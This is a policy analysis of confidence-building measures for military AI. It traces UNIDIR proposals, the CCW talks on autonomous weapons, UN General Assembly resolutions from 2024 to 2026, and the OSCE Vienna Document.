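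Delegates also complained that discussions of CBMs focus on the dangers of AI and neglect its benefits, such as better awareness on the battlefield, the possible protection of civilians and economic development. They asked for measures aimed at specific problems, such as malicious use or the effect of AI on certain weapons. This request is consistent with the high impact score for principles on particular applications, and is a reason to avoid measures that treat every use of AI as suspect.

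Several participants supported a call to "close the gaps" between states that lead in AI and states that do not develop it. They wanted capacity-building to go further than it had in other fields. One reason was that officials need expertise to carry out a measure. Another was that voluntary measures sometimes become legally binding, so a state might later have to obey a measure that others designed when it had no experts in the room.

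The shortage of officials also led to disagreement over new forums. One view was that states need a balance between "too many" and "too few" forums and should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Others answered that a subject as broad as AI would inevitably involve several connected processes. The two positions may be compatible, because a small foreign ministry could follow AI in several existing bodies if each gave it an occasional session, but might struggle to staff another standing group.

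Delegates also suggested that states could cooperate by reporting incidents or by having some way to signal that a system had behaved unexpectedly. Such a signal would suit the case of the stray drone, where the neighbouring state needs to learn quickly that nobody ordered the crossing. The idea was not a separate item on UNIDIR's list, and UNIDIR did not put it to a vote.

### The 2025 road map

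The idea reappeared a year later. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, set out ten steps for governments and international bodies. Puscas was one of the six authors. Their funders were much the same as before, though without France and the United Kingdom. The first step is a process under UN auspices on military AI as a whole, which states could use to develop CBMs, among other things. The authors suggest four:

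- voluntary exchanges of information;
- notification of certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments, so that other states do not misread them;
- joint groups of technical experts from different armed forces, to share best practices on safety;
- a mechanism through which states report accidents and near misses involving AI, so that all can learn from them.

These measures are closer to older CBMs than the 2024 list was. Notification goes back to the Helsinki rules, and aviation-style reporting of near misses would give states something concrete to exchange. Neither is easy to apply to AI. The Helsinki rules covered exercises above a set number of troops, but Persi Paoli and colleagues do not specify which AI-enabled exercises would need notice, and this will get harder to decide as armed forces use AI for routine tasks such as logistics. A government that reports a near miss also reveals to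 its rivals where its systems are weak. States might therefore find it easier to start by privately telling the neighbour concerned than by reporting to everyone.

Most of the ten earlier measures have some counterpart in the road map, but often in a different role.

| Measure on the 2024 list | Nearest counterpart in the 2025 road map |
|---|---|
| National AI strategies | A national strategy on AI in security and defence |
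| Definitions and standards for AI safety | Joint technical groups between armed forces |
| Legal reviews | Repeated legal checks within each country's defence institutions |
| Military-to-military dialogues | Dialogues to share lessons for training |
| Civilian research and Track II | Input from academics and companies to UN talks |
| Principles for high-risk uses | General principles for military AI; national choices about uses to avoid |
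| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | A possible code of conduct for military AI generally |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing throughout a system's life; possible international protocols |
| Non-proliferation and misuse | National safeguards against misuse and the diversion of retired systems |
| Expert group on CBMs for AI | A broader UN process on military AI |

UNIDIR therefore kept many of the subjects but not the list as a whole. Several measures became advice that individual governments can follow without any agreement with other states. The workshop scores are a poor guide to the four CBMs UNIDIR later suggested. Those four leave out talks between officers about scenarios that might escalate, one of the best-scoring options, but include notification and a reporting mechanism, which delegates never scored.

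The call for a UN process conflicts less with the survey than it seems to, because the process would be broader than the expert group, which was the least popular option. The group would have dealt only with CBMs, adding another specialised meeting. The platform proposed in the road map would cover military AI as a whole and could connect discussions now scattered across separate bodies. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that this fragmentation could leave loopholes for malicious actors. They also concede that consensus may be difficult, because states disagree about the benefits and risks of military AI and relations between them are tense.

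On the regional question, the road map recommends working at both levels. Regional bodies would develop CBMs suited to local conditions, then exchange experiences with other regions. Its examples are the African Union, the European Union, the ASEAN Regional Forum and the Organization of American States. The list omits the OSCE, which has the longest experience of military CBMs. UNIDIR's earlier report on regional consultations about military AI was available to draw on, as was the 2024 workshop.

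The ten measures of 2024 have barely reached the second stage of the five-stage scale. Delegates discussed them, but in a private workshop where no government had to stand by its answers. The four measures in the road map began as researchers' proposals, although delegates had already raised incident reporting.

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which invited states and others to submit their views by 11 April 2025. Persi Paoli and colleagues submitted a version of the road map in response, with CBMs among the tasks they proposed for the UN. UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their own submissions (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*). Some overlap between governments' submissions and UNIDIR's suggestions would therefore be unsurprising.

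## Confidence-building in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States had already discussed CBMs for autonomous weapons in a formal body when delegates at UNIDIR's workshop rated a code of conduct for such weapons 3.0 out of 4 for acceptability. The parties to the CCW have debated these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, most recently in a group of governmental experts open to all parties. Diplomats call this group the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems). These weapons can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening.

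### CBMs on the timetable

Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, who chaired the group in 2023, put CBMs on the timetable for that year's March session, in the same slot as risk mitigation. Puscas notes that CBMs were on the timetable again in March 2024. Risk mitigation covers steps such as training operators or limiting how long a weapon can operate and how far it can travel. A government can take most of these steps alone with its own weapons, whereas a CBM has to reassure another government.

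A May 2023 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) gave risk mitigation three paragraphs but did not use the term "confidence-building". It did contain one measure that fits the definition of a confidence-building measure, stating that exchanging best practices between states "could enhance" legal reviews of weapons. The draft also called for mechanisms to report and investigate incidents that might have broken the laws of war, but did not ask states to report such incidents to one another. It had no code of conduct. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the report that the group adopted that month said that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

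### Four views of what CBMs are for

Puscas observed that states with very different aims supported CBMs, each in a way that matched its existing position on a treaty.

Pakistan proposed a legal instrument in March 2023 and argued that CBMs are meaningful alongside binding rules, which they complement but do not replace. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, had warned in a 2022 working paper against treating CBMs as a substitute for a treaty. For example, without common rules on how much human control a weapon needs, a government that shares its legal reviews can show only that the weapon passed the government's own test. Another government may apply a looser test and report the same result. Austria, which also wants a treaty, warned in September 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

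The United Kingdom told the group in March 2023 that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". It added that CBMs would not rule out a later treaty and that states would still need them to implement one. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this view, because its parties found that they needed declarations as well as a ban. The poor record of those declarations is a problem for both sides of the argument. Pakistan's and the United Kingdom's claims are compatible, since a state can want both a treaty and CBMs, but the two countries disagree over whether CBMs are worth having without a treaty.

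Russia treats CBMs as useful in their own right. Its 2022 working paper, as Puscas summarises it, simply described their role in regional and global collective security. Russia's wider position explains why it does not tie them to a treaty. At a September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If existing law is sufficient, governments still lack assurance that others follow it, and CBMs could provide some. Russia offered something of this kind in 2023, when it submitted its armed forces' concept for developing and using AI-enabled weapons as a working paper.

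In March 2023, Türkiye asked for "a step-by-step approach" that would give priority to CBMs and so create better conditions for moving forward. There is some support for this approach in European history, where the Helsinki measures led to the tighter Stockholm rules eleven years later. But on the last day of the group's work in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the work should neither be a step towards a legally binding instrument nor form the basis for one.

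### One clause in the drafts

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW (2025) later restated it, along with "other possible measures". Those measures could have included CBMs. The new chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in August 2024 and revised it as states commented. Diplomats called it the rolling text. It had no formal standing, and Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that states did not have to adopt the final version.

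The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still did not mention confidence-building. It kept the measure on legal reviews in a different form. States were now "encouraged" to exchange relevant practices, which is firmer than saying that an exchange could help. But the exchange was explicitly voluntary, and states were to bear in mind national security and commercial secrecy, so a government could take part and disclose very little.

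The provision on incidents had become narrower. States were to have "internal" mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations of the laws of war. Under this wording, an air force whose drone attacked a neighbouring country's vehicle by mistake would report to its own superiors, but no one would have to contact the neighbour. A confidence-building measure would require that contact.

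The talks have probably neglected CBMs partly because the CCW is a humanitarian treaty. Most of the rolling text is about whether a weapon can be used without unlawfully harming civilians, while CBMs mainly address the risk that a weapon could start or widen a conflict by mistake. The two concerns overlap where the text deals with "unintended engagements", for which it recommends clear interfaces, guidance and training. These measures would make accidents rarer, but they would not help another government tell an accident from an attack.

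Stop Killer Robots went further in its statement *Box IV* (2026), asking for the section containing legal reviews to become a set of legal requirements. Delegations that opposed a treaty pushed for weaker text, and they had more success in the final week.

### The cuts of September 2026

The draft report of July 2026 required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep these requirements and the draft's detailed measures on human control. The group adopted its report by consensus without the four requirements in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock on the 4th.

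Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

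None of these cuts removed a CBM as such, but they still matter for confidence-building, because a government would most like to know how predictable and reliable its neighbour's weapons are. An agreed requirement would have given states a subject for their exchanges. France listed other topics that the report had deferred, including legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical side of testing. The December draft had covered both in some form.

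Legal reviews remained in the report, in paragraph 37. Türkiye stated for the record that each state would carry them out according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Neither the chair's summary of the report nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions the clause on exchanging practices, so it is unclear whether that clause survived. If it did, one CBM for autonomous weapons has reached the third of the five stages, a mention in an agreed text; otherwise, it got only as far as a draft.

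The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may also complicate reviews. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it could cover sensors and data-processing software merely because they can feed information to such a weapon. Two governments might then both say that they review their autonomous weapons while reviewing quite different things. Comparing how they conduct reviews would at least reveal the difference.

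A week after the report, two governments asked for such comparisons. The United States said voluntary exchanges on how states apply the laws of war to these weapons would help in drafting an instrument. It also called them a "confidence building and transparency measure that will be beneficial on its own". India asked for a mandate to let states discuss how they were carrying out the agreed elements and exchange best practices.

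### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference of November 2026 had to decide what the group would do next. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

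Russia used the consensus rule to block the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally. Løvold (2026) tracks the wording of the mandate through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but most of his account consists of successive drafts that others can check.

| When | Wording of the mandate |
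|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
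| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

News reports differed on what the decision meant. Associated Press reported an agreement to extend discussions for two years. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the expert group would keep drafting rules until 2028 and would recommend whether to make them binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

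The mandate's wording suggests something between another round of discussion and the start of treaty negotiations. The group's previous task was to formulate "elements of an instrument". It is now supposed to elaborate an instrument, producing the document itself, with a report due in 2028. However, the parties removed the word "negotiate" and left the document's legal status open. The group's 2023 mandate was also to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and no treaty followed.

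The mandate as reported does not mention CBMs, but it leaves room for them. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Switzerland had said in September that it was open to a similar combination. A non-binding part would be a natural place for the exchanges that the United States and India asked for. It could also include measures the group has barely discussed, such as a contact point for incidents.

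### Do CBMs delay a treaty?

Supporters of a treaty have reason to be suspicious of CBMs. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye were among the states that resisted binding rules in November. All three have spoken in favour of CBMs, as has Russia, which refused the word "negotiate". The United States also proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. After a decade of meetings, voluntary measures can look to a government like one more subject to discuss before binding rules. Austria said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and Panama proposed limiting any group with such a mandate to five days of meetings.

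However, the record does not show that CBMs held up a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and focused mostly on a rolling text about prohibitions, human control and accountability. In November the parties fought over the words "negotiate" and "protocol", and in Løvold's account, no state offered a package of CBMs instead. Opponents of a treaty did not need such a package, because the consensus rule let any one of them stop negotiations.

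The British reply, that states would need CBMs even with a treaty, is sound, but it does not address the worry that voluntary measures take time away from work on rules, especially for small delegations. The American reply addresses this worry better. If governments compare how they review weapons, they may learn which rules they could accept, which would help with the drafting.

The United States and India can also act on their suggestion without the group. A voluntary exchange needs only a few willing governments and could start before the group reports in 2028. It would give treaty supporters some evidence about whether the offer was serious.

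## The UN General Assembly's work on military AI, 2024–2026

The Geneva talks cover weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator. Armed forces also use AI to sort drone footage, predict which engines will fail and recommend courses of action to commanders. Every year since 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands have brought resolutions on these wider uses to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The two countries had already founded the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on military AI outside the UN.

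### Three resolutions in three years

| Text | Vote | What it set up |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| Resolution 80/58, 1 December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Third text, 30 October 2026 | 171 for, in the First Committee | A "structured dialogue" |

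In the first resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It asked for views on uses other than autonomous weapons, to avoid duplicating the Geneva talks. The sponsors of the second resolution gathered 63 co-sponsors and proposed only a short meeting. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000, mostly for conference services such as interpretation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. By comparison, it estimated that conference services alone for the new cyber mechanism would cost $467,000 in 2026.

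The Assembly's paragraphs ordering the report and the meeting do not mention CBMs. Under resolution 80/58, as quoted by UNODA, states were to "share perspectives" on the Secretary-General's report, including its "next steps". The Assembly also urged states to "pursue national, regional, subregional and global efforts" on military AI, a phrase that could cover both a hotline and a training course.

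The Assembly does not object to CBMs in general. At the same session it adopted a resolution on regional CBMs without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A text supporting CBMs in outer space passed by 173 votes to 3. But that text is based on a report that government experts agreed in 2013, and states have no agreed list of measures for AI.

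### What governments proposed

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's 151-page report, consists mostly of replies to the first resolution. Thirty-one governments and the European Union replied by the April 2025 deadline. They included seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, among them China and Russia, but not the United States or North Korea. Egypt was the only African government to reply.

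Four of the governments that wrote about confidence-building mainly wanted states to share information.

| Government | Proposal | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Exchange information and consult on good practices and lessons learned | Transparency and cooperation |
| Indonesia | Share national policies and strategies, lessons learned and, "where appropriate", military AI capabilities | Transparency |
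| Japan | More transparency about military AI | Transparency |
| France | Exchange best practices in a UN process, and promote CBMs that it did not specify | Transparency |

Indonesia's proposal would reveal the most, because it covers what a country's military AI can do, but the words "where appropriate" would still let each government decide what to disclose. Japan's defence ministry had already published a policy in July 2024 that names seven fields in which it will concentrate its use of AI, including target identification and command and control. The policy also calls human involvement essential. Neighbouring countries can learn from the policy where Japan intends to use AI, but not how well the systems work.

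Other governments suggested similar steps without calling them CBMs. Austria wanted states to compare experiences, and Israel recommended continued discussions on how states deploy and use military AI. China asked all countries, especially the major powers, to "refrain from seeking absolute military superiority through AI". That is a constraint by Puscas's test, but China did not define superiority, so no outsider could tell whether a country had complied.

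UNIDIR's submission, which included notification of certain AI-enabled exercises, is more specific than any of these proposals. For example, a government can support an exchange of lessons learned without deciding which lessons it would disclose.

The Secretary-General's summary lists CBMs among eleven priorities for future talks but gives no examples. His own conclusions leave the subject to regional organisations, which he calls "uniquely equipped to develop and implement transparency and confidence-building measures". For military AI as a whole, he recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" at the UN. The cyber precedent supports starting with regional bodies, because the OSCE and the OAS had working contact lists years before the UN did. It also suggests that regional bodies will not be enough, since a regional list does not help two governments that belong to different regions.

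States disagreed over what form a UN process should take. Several wanted an open-ended working group, the type of body that produced the cyber directory. Others thought a new process inappropriate for now, and one view was that any process should work by consensus. Egypt asked for a single UN platform to replace the scattered initiatives. France thought the First Committee might be a suitable forum and said the states that build and use these systems had to take part.

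States also disagreed over the word "responsible", which is in the title of the REAIM summits and appears throughout the resolutions. Iran called the term too abstract and proposed "peaceful" instead. Mexico voted for the 2025 text but complained that its drafters had decided in advance what "responsible" meant. It was also uneasy that the text recognised talks among small groups of like-minded countries. The dispute over "responsible" matters less for confidence-building than for a code of conduct, because two governments can tell each other about an exercise without agreeing on whether it was responsible.

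### Why the United States changed its vote

Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor. Israel did the same. Burundi, North Korea and Russia also voted against the second resolution.

Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two votes. The American delegate told the First Committee that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States welcomed engagement with other nations on the subject, but outside the UN. It also rejected the text's reference to human rights law, a point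 on which India abstained.

The sponsors could not answer this directly because the Committee's rules, as recorded in a United Nations transcript, bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own text. They had made their case earlier, when they introduced the draft. The Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" that respected the different paces of states. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," the delegate said, adding that states should define one together as their understanding grew. South Korea presented the Geneva meeting as one step in that process.

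A three-day meeting that ends in a factual summary cannot control anyone's armed forces. The American objection is about where the meetings might lead, and the Dutch reply offers little reassurance because an undecided endpoint could still be a treaty. The cyber talks began with one draft resolution and led to a permanent body 27 years later.

But in the same speech, the American delegate accepted that permanent body, the cyber mechanism. The United States joined the consensus on the understanding that the mechanism would not add exorbitant costs and that the UN's only operational role in capacity-building would be to facilitate voluntary arrangements. It did not think the forum, which had spent years on voluntary measures, had become a regime of central control.

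Ten months later the United States asked the Geneva group on autonomous weapons for voluntary exchanges and called them a confidence-building measure. One explanation for the difference is that the CCW and the cyber mechanism both work by consensus, while in the Assembly 167 other states can outvote the United States. If so, the United States might find it easier to join a process on military AI that decided by consensus, though such a process would also be easier to block.

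Russia had also voted against the first resolution, and its objections were more detailed. Its delegate said the text promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks of a technology that could reduce errors in combat. Russia also doubted that the Geneva meeting was worth holding, since the UN Disarmament Commission could discuss the subject at no extra cost. It asked what status the final report would have and who would approve it. It feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where it said a limited number of states had restated well-known positions.

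States also voted separately on fourteen paragraphs of the text. The paragraph that set the format of the Geneva meeting and opened it to companies, academics and civil society drew the most opposition, with four votes against. Russia had complained that another paragraph promoted regional formats that were not inclusive, but said it would only abstain. That paragraph passed by 149 votes to none.

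### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the opening session was to establish "a shared baseline" with an overview of the resolution and the Secretary-General's report. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the exchanges the first such gathering under UN auspices. He writes for the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group.

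Experts described how armed forces use AI, and many participants said it raises the risk of unintended escalation by leaving less time for human judgement. The applications discussed included the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier in the year. The United States did not attend, so other governments could not ask an American official how operators check the system's suggestions, which is the kind of question confidence-building exchanges are meant to address.

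In one session, participants discussed possible responses, including a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting and non-binding options such as exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not reach consensus on any of them. Klare describes Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", but Russia has supported voluntary measures in the talks on autonomous weapons.

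One of the more practical contributions came from Irma Arguello of NPSGlobal, who spoke about countries that buy military AI from abroad. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (Arguello, 2026), the brief that grew out of her remarks, covers checks before purchase, systems that buyers can audit, and communication about incidents. It also lists five questions for a government to ask before it signs a contract. Most states are more likely to buy such systems than to build them, and a buyer that cannot audit a system will have trouble explaining the system's failures to a neighbour. A contract that lets the buyer inspect the software and disclose faults would make incident reports more useful.

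India, a co-sponsor of the resolution, said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. Several delegations said the same about nuclear weapons. Governments can make such statements of principle without disclosing anything about their own forces.

Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next. The next step was a third resolution. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the First Committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 of the UN's 193 members in favour, eight more than had voted for the second resolution in the Committee. Like the first two, it also needed a vote in the full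 Assembly.

It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The name suggests something more regular than the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, but it does not settle what participants may decide. In Geneva they could only talk, and UNODA then wrote a factual summary. The cyber working group adopted its own reports, and the first global CBMs came out of those. If participants in the dialogue can also adopt a report, they could agree on a text about exchanging information on military AI, which they have so far only discussed. If the dialogue ends in another secretariat summary, CBMs will remain at the stage they reached in June.

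In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) suggest that the June exchanges could be the start of a forum that brings together the many existing initiatives. They expect this to be difficult because great powers are reluctant to make norms together. The forum could begin work on CBMs before all the great powers join, since the cyber directory opened with fewer than half of the UN's members. But exchanges on military AI would reduce the risk of war most if the countries with the most advanced systems took part, and the United States and Russia both voted against holding the first ones.

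### A demand about nuclear weapons

The Assembly came closest to a constraint in a separate text, resolution 80/23, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Mexico and other states proposed it. They were concerned that a technical failure could lead to the accidental use of a nuclear weapon.

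The resolution's first paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that integrate AI. Few UN texts on military AI use such a strong verb, but it does not make the resolution binding.

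The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

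The votes of France, the United Kingdom and the United States seem odd at first, because all three committed themselves in 2022 to human control in this field, as Japan recalled in its submission to the Secretary-General. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed a similar principle in November 2024. In his report, the Secretary-General similarly urges nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision on nuclear use.

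The wording may explain part of the difference. The three governments had promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution covers command, control and communications systems as a whole. Such a system includes software that reroutes messages around a damaged relay station, but a government might not regard every rerouting decision as a critical action. A government can decide for itself which actions are critical under its own commitment, but it would be held to the Assembly's wording under the resolution. The phrase about eliminating nuclear weapons also ties the demand to a disarmament agenda that these states often resist at the UN.

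The United States had a broader reason for voting no. Klare considers its vote consistent with the view it had expressed on the other AI text, that the UN should not govern the technology at all. On that reasoning, the United States might have voted against even a resolution that copied the American commitment word for word.

The text meets Puscas's test for a constraint, but it is much weaker as a confidence-building measure. Such a measure reassures others because the state concerned has accepted it, and two thirds of the states this demand addresses rejected it. Nobody could inspect their nuclear command systems to check whether they complied despite rejecting it. The 2022 commitment has fewer supporters and less demanding wording, but other governments can learn more from it about what three nuclear powers intend to do.

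The resolution is still useful because it puts on record that 118 states regard human control as a requirement. Klare writes that it also encourages states to explore the dangers together. This could lead to a transparency measure, such as each nuclear-armed state declaring which tasks in its command system it will never automate. Such a declaration would be more specific than a general promise of human control, and a government could issue it without accepting the resolution.

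### Civilian AI on a separate track

The UN handles military AI in the First Committee and the disarmament bodies, separately from civilian AI. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings open to governments, companies and researchers, covers only non-military uses, as does the scientific panel that works alongside it. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that world leaders adopted with the Pact for the Future in 2024.

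There are practical reasons for separating civilian and military talks on AI. Developing countries use the civilian meetings to ask for computing power, training and a say in the rules, and defence ministries would bring demands for secrecy into those talks. The First Committee's diplomats also have experience in arms control. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that AI appeared on agendas across intergovernmental forums inside and outside the UN in 2025, and describes it as a many-sided issue that needs a many-sided response.

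States are divided over the civilian work too. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN press release, reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI in development. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Russian state media report, says the draft expressly excludes military applications and states that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or companies. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

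The arguments were mostly about procedure. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to procedure. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Global Dialogue.

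A year after voting against three days of UN talks on military AI, Russia sought a larger UN role in civilian AI. Japan, Norway and Switzerland, none of which had opposed the military text, voted against the Russian one. The United States opposed both. Governments other than the United States seem to object less to the UN discussing AI than to the forum and wording their rivals prefer. A CBM acceptable to both Russia and the West would probably need sponsors from both, which neither text had.

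### General-purpose models

The division works well for an AI-guided missile or a program that marks school exams, but badly for general-purpose models such as the language models behind chatbots. The same model can help a teacher, a hacker and an intelligence officer, so the forum that could discuss it depends on who is using it.

| What happens | UN forum that could discuss it |
|---|---|
| A health ministry uses the model to plan vaccinations | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
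| An army uses it to recommend targets | First Committee track on military AI |
| A government's hackers use it to write malware | Global Mechanism on cyber security |
| A terrorist group uses it to plan a biological weapon | Meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Its developer finds in testing that it could do all of this | Global Dialogue, but only as a civilian matter |

The last case is the hardest to fit into either UN process. Suppose a company learns that its new model can break into military networks, and tells its own government. Other governments would want to know whether that government's armed forces will use the model and whether criminals could obtain it. Early notice, like that given before a large military exercise, and a contact for questions might keep them from assuming the worst. But the Global Dialogue cannot discuss the military side, and the First Committee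 track begins with military use, which has not yet happened.

The Secretary-General called the movement of civilian AI into the military domain "a growing cause for concern" and urged states to examine how the line between the two is blurring, but he did not propose a measure to address it. In their submissions, Austria and Germany warned that language models could help people make biological weapons, and Japan wrote that it had become extremely difficult to tell civilian technologies from security technologies.

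Governments drew different conclusions from this. Indonesia wanted rules on military AI to apply to technology companies, which it said should monitor and communicate their products' risks. Egypt wanted the UN talks to focus on the military domain and leave out wider security questions, and France wanted a process centred on specifically military issues. Japan feared that singling out particular AI technologies could discourage civilian innovation. Several states insisted that new rules should not impede peaceful uses, especially in developing countries. Countries that depend on foreign models have reason to worry that suppliers will use a warning about a model to justify withholding it.

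States could deal with some of these risks without changing the division. The June exchanges were open to industry, and if the structured dialogue is too, a company could explain there how it tests a model before an army buys it. Governments can use the cyber directory when an attack is already under way. Neither the dialogue nor the directory would oblige a government to warn others about a model that nobody has yet misused.

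The Security Council can discuss civilian and military AI together because it deals with threats to peace, whatever their source. South Korea convened an open debate on AI there in September 2025, and about 80 member states and observers took part. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Council in November 2026 that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, and two of them, the United States and Russia, had voted against even informal exchanges on military AI.

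## The OSCE and proposals to extend the Vienna Document to AI

The UN Secretary-General has left confidence-building on military AI largely to regional organisations, of which the OSCE has the longest experience with confidence-building. Under its Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, 57 states commit to sharing information about their armed forces. Researchers have proposed extending the document's methods to AI. But the document has only partly worked since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the OSCE's recorded discussions of military AI have not produced a confidence-building measure.

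### How the Vienna Document works

The Vienna Document covers land forces and has some rules for combat aircraft and helicopters, but it does not cover navies. Each year, every participating state declares its units, personnel and major weapons to the others. States also report their defence plans, spending and doctrine.

Graef (2025) explains in *From crisis to strategy* that a state must announce an exercise of at least 9,000 troops and invite observers once it reaches 13,000. Both thresholds are lower than those of 1986, but few exercises reached them after the Cold War. Since 2005 most announcements have been voluntary or made under a 2012 decision that requires a state with no large exercise to announce one smaller exercise. A multinational exercise can also stay below the thresholds, because each host announces only what happens on its own territory under a single command.

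Thresholds based on troop numbers would work poorly for AI, because an exercise with several hundred autonomous drones might need few operators yet alarm a neighbour more than a division on manoeuvres.

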